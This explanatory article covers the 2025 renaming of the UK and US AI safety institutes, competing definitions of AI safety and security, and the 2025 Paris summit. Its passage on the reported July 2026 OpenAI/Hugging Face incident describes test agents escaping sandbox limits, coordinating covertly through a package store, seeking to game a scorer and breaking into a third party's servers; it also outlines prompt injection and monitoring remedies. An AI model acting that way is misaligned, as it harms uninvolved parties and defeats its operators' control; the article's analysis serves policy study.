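# The 2025 shift from AI safety to AI security in government institutions and policy

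## How governments came to have AI safety institutes, and what was renamed

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, researches the dangers they may pose, and advises ministers and officials. Britain and the United States created the first two in the same week of November 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American government turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies continued to test models. People disagree about what else changed with the names, and much of the disagreement is about the two bodies' original purpose.

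### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

The institutes are best known for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in November 2023. Some of this testing is pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. For example, government scientists may get early access to a new chatbot and test whether it could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon.

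*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave two reasons for a government to test AI models. AI companies already tested their own models, but they followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

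Besides testing models, the institutes do research, some of it on testing methods, since a poor test can miss some of a model's abilities. They also pass information between companies, universities, other governments and their own ministers. The department thought the British institute could be a trusted intermediary, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI firms can tell one another.

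The department stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations have no pass mark. It relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The leading companies had pledged priority access to its predecessor, but the department said only that it would seek the same for the institute. The American body also works through voluntary agreements with developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept this arrangement when it set out CAISI's tasks in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

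A developer can therefore release a model despite a worrying result from either institute. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, was still only urging companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though he added that the government would legislate where necessary (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

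### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Much of the argument over the new names is about which dangers a government institute should study, and it relies on three terms. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write ten thousand personal letters to pensioners. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools) might break into another company's servers because that was the quickest way to finish an exercise. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, for example because it keeps copying itself to new computers faster than anyone can shut the copies down. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, since its operators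 may notice the problem and switch it off.

Real cases emerged in the summer of 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about incidents reported by OpenAI, the AI company Anthropic and the UK institute in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents set up an unintended communication channel and coordinated over several days. Narayan stressed that everything happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that some of the tasks were impossible to complete as set. The UK institute stopped the activity and investigated after detecting its own incident.

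No person intended these actions, so they fit the definition of misalignment and can be classed as a safety problem. Narayan, however, treated them as a security problem, speaking of "new security challenges" and looking to better containment, monitoring and cyber-security practice for the remedy.

### The British institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. Under its chair, Ian Hogarth, the taskforce recruited researchers to evaluate frontier models from inside government. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed on the first day to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities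 and risks of AI. The UK AI Safety Institute later counted 28 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union.

On the second day the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. It sat within the science department and had two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed with the department's policy staff, while the institute handled research and evaluation.

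The department gave the new body a very broad mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised work on the whole range of dangers, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the remote possibility that humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The planned early evaluations covered cyber-crime, biological or chemical weapons, privacy harms, biased outputs, effects on democracy, and the ability of a model to deceive its operators or copy itself.

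The promise went further than the agenda of the summit where Sunak's ministers made it. A few weeks earlier, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. The founding paper already put "AI safety and security" in scope, and the department intended to draw on specialists from defence and national security.

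### The American institute

The United States announced its AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were in Britain for the summit. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the institute was to help the Commerce Department carry out its share of the order. The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

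The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the US AISI would lead the government's efforts on AI safety and trust, mainly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination as another of its tasks. Like the British institute, the American one was therefore meant from the start to address social harms as well as catastrophic ones.

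The US AISI's strategy followed in May 2024, at the opening of a second international summit, held in Seoul. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and coordination it needs (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024)). Raimondo also announced that the US AISI would help launch an international network of AI safety institutes. The American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards work, described the US AISI's remit as the full range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights (ANSI, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024)).

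The case for the US AISI already included innovation and national security. A slide by Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, in a June 2024 presentation read, "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation" (NIST, 2024). In November 2024 the institute began chairing a new taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in which the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health joined it to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. NIST later added a note to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) that the group had continued to grow under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

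### The new names

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. The initials AISI stayed the same. Kyle also set up a partnership with the research arm of the Ministry of Defence and a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry). The UK government stated in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle said that its work would not change. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise, at least if that promise is taken literally, and much of the later criticism begins with this apparent conflict.

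Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as Commerce secretary, announced CAISI on 3 June 2025 and presented it as pro-innovation. The centre stayed inside NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements, but its evaluations would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also gave it openly competitive tasks: comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors (hidden means of access) in foreign systems, and guarding against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American technology.

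On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as Yadav reported in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American body's third name. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the order applies the phrase to the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 list of functions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre does have a part in the Trump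 administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The British government kept the institute's 2025 name, but by the end of 2026 it was again talking about safety. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, called for international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reported his promise to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At his request, the UK AI Security Institute published its warning to him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times, in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quoted the institute's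 warning that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be enough for much more capable systems. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), contrasted Burnham's position with that of Trump, who had made winning the AI race against China a national priority and dismissed the need for international guardrails.

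| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The British government announces the taskforce that later becomes the UK institute |
| 1 November 2023 | The US Department of Commerce announces the US AISI, inside NIST |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit and launches the AI Safety Institute |
| 21 May 2024 | The US AISI receives its strategy; Raimondo announces an international network of institutes |
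| 20 November 2024 | The US AISI forms the TRAINS taskforce as the network prepares for its first meeting, in San Francisco |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US AISI becomes CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the US AI Action Plan |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute report incidents in which AI agents exceeded their operators' intentions |
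| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to write "super intelligence"; CAISI becomes CAISSI soon afterwards |
| 12 October 2026 | The British government announces preparations for serious incidents with autonomous AI agents |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham calls for human control of AI; the UK institute publishes its letter |

### How people have read the change

The British government describes the name change as a clarification. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. In the United States, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also saw the core mission continuing under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms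 Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Others saw a change of priorities. GovInsider's headline was *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025). Carvao (2025), writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

Some critics went further and argued that the public had lost protection. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (UKAuthority, 2025) quoted one who praised fast action on criminal misuse but feared that, with bias "explicitly cut out" of the institute's scope, a range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was concerned about militarisation. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the AI Security Institute's partnership with the research arm of the Ministry of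 Defence as a sign that the British government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It warned that such systems carry significant risks and that their cyber vulnerabilities can themselves threaten national security.

On a more hopeful reading, the security framing helps safety work. A government with little interest in "safety" may still pay for the same tests and controls if they are presented as a defence against spies, criminals and rival states.

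## What safety and security mean when applied to AI

In engineering, safety concerns harm without an attacker, such as a bridge collapsing in a storm, while security concerns an intelligent adversary, such as a burglar or a hacker. The distinction matters to a government institute because the two need different methods and staff. It is harder to draw for AI, and governments, companies and researchers do not all draw it in the same place.

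### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum (CRC), a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and checks that his number matches hers. This catches most accidental errors, but Eve can intercept the message, rewrite it and compute a new checksum. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code (MAC), which depends on a secret key as well as the message, so Eve cannot compute it without the key.

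Safety engineers can therefore rely on statistics in a way that security engineers cannot. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for standards writers, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", lists failure rates and the coverage of known hazards among the typical evidence for safety. Engineers also add safety margins, for example by building a bridge to carry several times its expected load.

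A margin of that kind gives little protection against a saboteur, who looks for the one bolt that holds everything up. Past attack rates are also a poor guide, because attackers change their methods when a defence works. Security engineers start instead with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. They also use red teams, who play the attacker and try to break in. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in ten thousand ordinary conversations, that may be a tolerable accident rate, but a criminal who finds the question that produces the answer can ask it every time.

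Zhao also cites a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao does not offer this as a complete definition, since a cyberattack on a train's brakes harms the system, which may then harm its environment.

### Definitions by intent, and some hard cases

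Lin and colleagues apply the older distinction between safety and security to AI, separating the two by whether harm is intended. They define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their account, a security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use.

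This distinction makes many cases easy to sort. It is a safety failure when a medical system misreads an X-ray because of a blemish on the image, and a security failure when someone corrupts the system's training data to skew its diagnoses. A system can also be secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased against some patients. Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety problem, so the British decision to drop bias in 2025 at least fits the institute's new name.

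A hijacked self-driving car that crashes is only slightly harder to classify, because both labels apply. The hijacking is a security breach, and it causes the crash, which is a safety failure.

Prompt injection is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. Someone hides an instruction in text that an AI system will read, such as an email telling an office assistant to forward the whole inbox. Lin and colleagues classify this as a security attack, but they also trace some of the weakness to models that follow instructions too readily, which they regard as an alignment problem and therefore a matter of safety. A developer could treat it as a security problem by filtering the emails, or as a safety problem by training the model to ignore instructions in them.

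The definitions work least well for ordinary criminal misuse. Suppose a fraudster downloads a model that has no safeguards and uses it to write scam letters to pensioners. This is not a safety failure, because he intends the harm. It also falls outside the formal definition of security, because he does not attack the model, which works as it should. Lin and colleagues list preventing deliberate misuse among the tasks of security, but this goes beyond their own definition. The gap matters because criminal misuse is one of the main subjects that the British government gave its AI Security Institute.

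Other experts would call the fraudster a safety problem. Lin and colleagues point out that "safety" in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 included preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes". They also cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that definitions of "safety" and "security" were inconsistent across research communities.

### Three meanings of AI security

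"AI security" may mean protecting AI systems, protecting society from people who use AI to attack it, or a country's national security strategy.

Protecting AI systems is the most technical of these. Much of it concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for this field, drawn up with the help of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Its top ten priorities include tamper-resistant hardware for weights and better sharing of information about incidents. Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers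 check for it.

Gekker and colleagues' definition of AI security covers protecting AI systems, but also testing whether a model makes cyberattacks more likely, which is about protecting everyone else. They note that some recent usage extends the term to AI's wider role in national security strategy, which is not their main scope. Even so, the experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" ranked ninth on their list of the most cost-effective actions.

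Protecting society from AI-enabled attackers is separate from securing the model itself. A company may protect its model's weights from theft while a paying customer uses the model to plan a cyberattack. The British criminal misuse team and the government scientists who test models for chemical-weapons risks work on this problem.

In national security strategy, AI is a source of power among states. Lutnick's instruction to compare American systems with those of adversaries reflects this view. A country could do well in such a comparison even with a model that is easy to steal or that ignores its operators. This sense of security is also the closest to what international relations scholars call securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

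### Why misalignment fits neither word well

An AI system can be misaligned without an attack, so Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives under safety, along with software bugs and errors in a system's specification.

Safety methods mostly assume that a fault, such as a corroded bolt, will not lead to a deliberate search for other weak points. But an AI agent that meets a barrier on the way to its goal may try one route after another until it gets through, as a burglar would. Its developer then needs a threat model that treats the developer's own product as the threat. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted had this in mind when they ranked threat models for AI systems that attack their own host computers fifth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues also include the containment of "potentially malicious AI agents" in their definition of AI security.

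Security methods are not enough either. They take the adversary as given and concentrate on keeping it out. But the developer of a misaligned AI system created it and can find out which part of its training produced the misaligned behaviour. Restrictions and monitoring may contain the system for now, but they leave the cause in place, and the next model may be better at getting around them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

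In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party on their own.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models,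 and some of the tasks were impossible.

On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began using the package store as a message board, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Over the following days they got onto the internet, collected Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly exposed, and used them together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to break in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

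The investigators differ somewhat about why the agents broke in. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

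Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued with the attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon took part, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". These findings have limits. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the very long transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report disclosed.

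### Which label, and whose problem

The table applies each definition to the break-in. The last column gives the bodies whose existing work comes closest.

| Definition | Label for the break-in | Who would own the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering: harm without or with an intelligent adversary | Depends on whether a program can be an adversary | Accident investigators or security engineers |
| Intent, as in Lin and colleagues | Safety, if the developer's intention decides | OpenAI's alignment researchers; testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI |
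| Direction of harm, as in Zhao | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face | Each company for its own side; the police for Hugging Face's complaint |
| Protection of AI systems, as in Gekker and colleagues | Security: OpenAI failed to contain its agents | OpenAI's security team; government cyber-security agencies |
| Protection from people who use AI to attack | Not covered, since no person attacked | Nobody: a criminal misuse team would have no suspect |
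| National security strategy | Not covered, since no rival state took part | Defence and intelligence departments, if a state copied the method |
| Safety as the prevention of any serious harm from AI | Safety | A safety institute with a broad remit |

If the case is defined by intent, it matters whose intent counts. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agent had deliberately exploited Hugging Face's systems, but that OpenAI had not told it to attack the company. A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Lin and colleagues have human adversaries in mind: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. If only people can be adversaries, the incident was a safety failure, even though hundreds of programs carried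 out a coordinated hack.

Knowing the intent behind an incident is also of little help to the victim while it is responding. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "intrusion" by an autonomous agent system, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. The company rebuilt the affected systems and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It would have had to shut out an intruder sent by a criminal in the same way. The information needed to label the incident by intent became public five days later.

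OpenAI changed how it described the incident as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident". By 26 August, it was describing the agents' actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons on security and another on alignment. For security, the company is isolating its test computers more strictly and adding overlapping controls, so that no single flaw lets an agent out. For alignment, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the computers around them, and that both behaviors had increased as training went on. It is changing how it rewards models and expanding the automatic monitoring of their written reasoning. OpenAI estimates, with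 hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The two lists of remedies hardly overlap, so a team that worked from only one would have addressed either the security problems or the alignment problems, but not both.

Several American authorities took an interest, each from the perspective of its own work. MeriTalk reported that an official at FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, saw a reason to fix known software flaws faster. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded more details from OpenAI, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. METR asked for a process closer to air-accident investigation, in which independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst cases. It had already documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping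 test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

CAISI was already working on the general problem. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026), a set of slides, quotes the US AI Action Plan's call to prepare for AI system failures by adding AI to existing incident-response practice. "Failure" is a safety term, but the standards and response frameworks are to come from work with the AI and cyber-security industries.

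### One word in Chinese

Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The usual Chinese translation of the British institute's name therefore stayed the same when "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025. A Chinese promise to cooperate on AI *anquan* could refer to misaligned systems, stolen models or both, and an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

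Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science and engineering, thinks that using the Chinese word *anquan* for both safety and security causes practical mistakes. For example, the makers of a self-driving car under review might claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could still get past the checks on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. If the documents call this simply an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask for a better list of hazards and never ask for a threat model.

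Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for the protection of people and institutions, for instance in arrangements between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. Zhao rejects *anfang* (安防) because it suggests cameras and entry gates. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term in a note at first use.

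Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection, since *anquan* is fixed in Chinese laws, standards and textbooks. Zhao therefore proposes starting with new papers, courses and project documents, and letting *anbao* fall out of use if people do not find it useful. Zhao argues from examples and does not measure how often the shared word has misled people.

### Can the distinction carry policy?

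A sceptic could argue that the distinction between safety and security is too blurred for a government to base an institute's remit on it, and that a minister could use either word in the institute's name without changing its work. Different definitions classify the Hugging Face case differently, prompt injection is both a safety and a security problem, and Chinese engineers have built a large body of standards without separate words for the two.

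Zhao replies that two things can be closely connected and still be different. Doctors, for example, need to tell causes, symptoms and treatments apart even though they are connected. Zhao cites a framework by the researchers Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work fairly independently and exchange findings at set points. Lin and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a building, which needs both good locks and sound wiring because neither makes up for the lack of the other.

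The reply is convincing about methods, because hazard analysis and threat modelling address different questions, and a body that can do only one of them will miss things. It is less convincing about remits, because a real incident is not already classified as safety or security when it happens, and the classification may change as investigators learn more. A government can get round this by listing the tasks it wants done, such as testing whether agents stay inside their sandboxes and finding out why they try to leave. The second task is easier to neglect under the name "security", since a security team can fix the sandbox without examining how the model was trained.

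## The Paris summit of February 2025 and whether it was the turning point

The AI Action Summit, the third in the series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Three days after it closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The governments concerned had made several of the decisions that formed the turn away from AI safety before they arrived in Paris. Even so, both supporters and critics of the turn have dated it to the summit, and especially to a speech there by the American vice president, JD Vance. The timing is consistent with that view.

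### The French agenda

France hosted the summit, with India as co-host. More than 1,000 people attended, including heads of state, business executives and members of civil society, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Table.Media's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. No theme was devoted to the extreme risks of frontier models, which had been the reason for the Bletchley summit.

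Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher, attended the summit and described the result in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that groups wanting to present work on security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found that the harms AI was already causing got little attention. He was disappointed by the summit, but its list of themes supports his main point.

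European leaders used the summit to attract money. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, including €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre and other facilities and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. France gets about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, and Macron told investors they need only "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" (PBS's *At a high-stakes AI summit in Paris, Vance makes his debut*). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs". China Daily reported that she presented a €20 billion fund, which she expected to attract more than ten times that amount.

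Macron also promised lighter regulation on the first day, as Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* reported, and said that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". But he also told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Still, Macron had turned towards growth before Vance spoke, and Vance told the delegates he was pleased to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of their conversations.

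### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free from ideological bias, and AI should create jobs for American workers. He later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that winning it depended on building power plants and chip factories.

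Vance argued that the companies asking for safety rules are often the market leaders, and that politicians should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the company proposing it. This worry is reasonable, since a large firm can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot. But whether a company would gain from a rule is a separate question from whether the danger is real, and Vance did not discuss misaligned systems or loss of control.

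On bias, he recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI systems would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. He supported protecting children from online predators, but distinguished this from keeping adults from opinions that a government considers misinformation. In this part of the speech, "safety" included the social harms that the British and American institutes had taken on in 2023.

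Vance discussed security mainly as a contest between states. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and that his government would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He warned other countries that cheap technology from such regimes would give an "authoritarian master" a hold on their information infrastructure. He contrasted safety with opportunity, and did not propose "AI security" as a replacement for "AI safety". He also did not mention criminals who use AI, one of the main subjects of the renamed British institute.

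Vance ended his speech with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. The passage appears in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, a machine-corrected version posted by the GitHub user lmmx (2025). Vance then conceded that his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). He ranked safety below growth and did not say which safety concerns his government would keep.

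### The statement on inclusive and sustainable AI

The summit's closing text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The full text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, sustainability, and international coordination. People sometimes call it a safety declaration, which is misleading because "safe" appears under the second priority as one of seven adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure".

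The summit's statement has a three-sentence paragraph on "Trust and Safety" near the end. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The more concrete announcements were a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use.

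The Canadian copy lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries and regional blocs, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gave 63 signatories, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. The totals most likely differ because some governments joined later.

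Vance's speech cannot explain why the statement has so little on severe risk. The EU's member governments had already voted for it unanimously by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and EU officials circulated the text the next day with only a small change to the title. American negotiators could have influenced it earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is right, the United States got only the first of these, because the final text covers the environment and the United Nations at some length. The French organisers had shown little wish to discuss existential risk anyway.

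### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government gave no official reasons for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted. One possible reason is Vance's opposition to regulation, since the signatories endorsed several international efforts to govern AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that many observers thought the language on inclusion and digital divides was enough to keep an administration opposed to diversity programmes from signing.

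The British government briefly explained that it agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated this explanation almost word for word. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister also told reporters that the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" and denied that the decision was about the United States.

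The complaint about national security is accurate, because the statement does not contain the phrase. But a government can sign a text it finds incomplete, and Britain signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC it was hard to see what ministers could disagree with in the statement. The BBC also reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. Diplomacy may therefore have mattered as much as the wording, despite what the spokesman said.

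Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. Britain objected that the text contained too little about one class of danger, while Vance objected to policy that overemphasized danger.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The titles of the four summits suggest a steady move away from safety. Their declarations and commitments give a less even picture.

| Summit | Title | Severe risk in the declarations | Commitments |
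|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Leading companies and several governments backed state testing of models before release |
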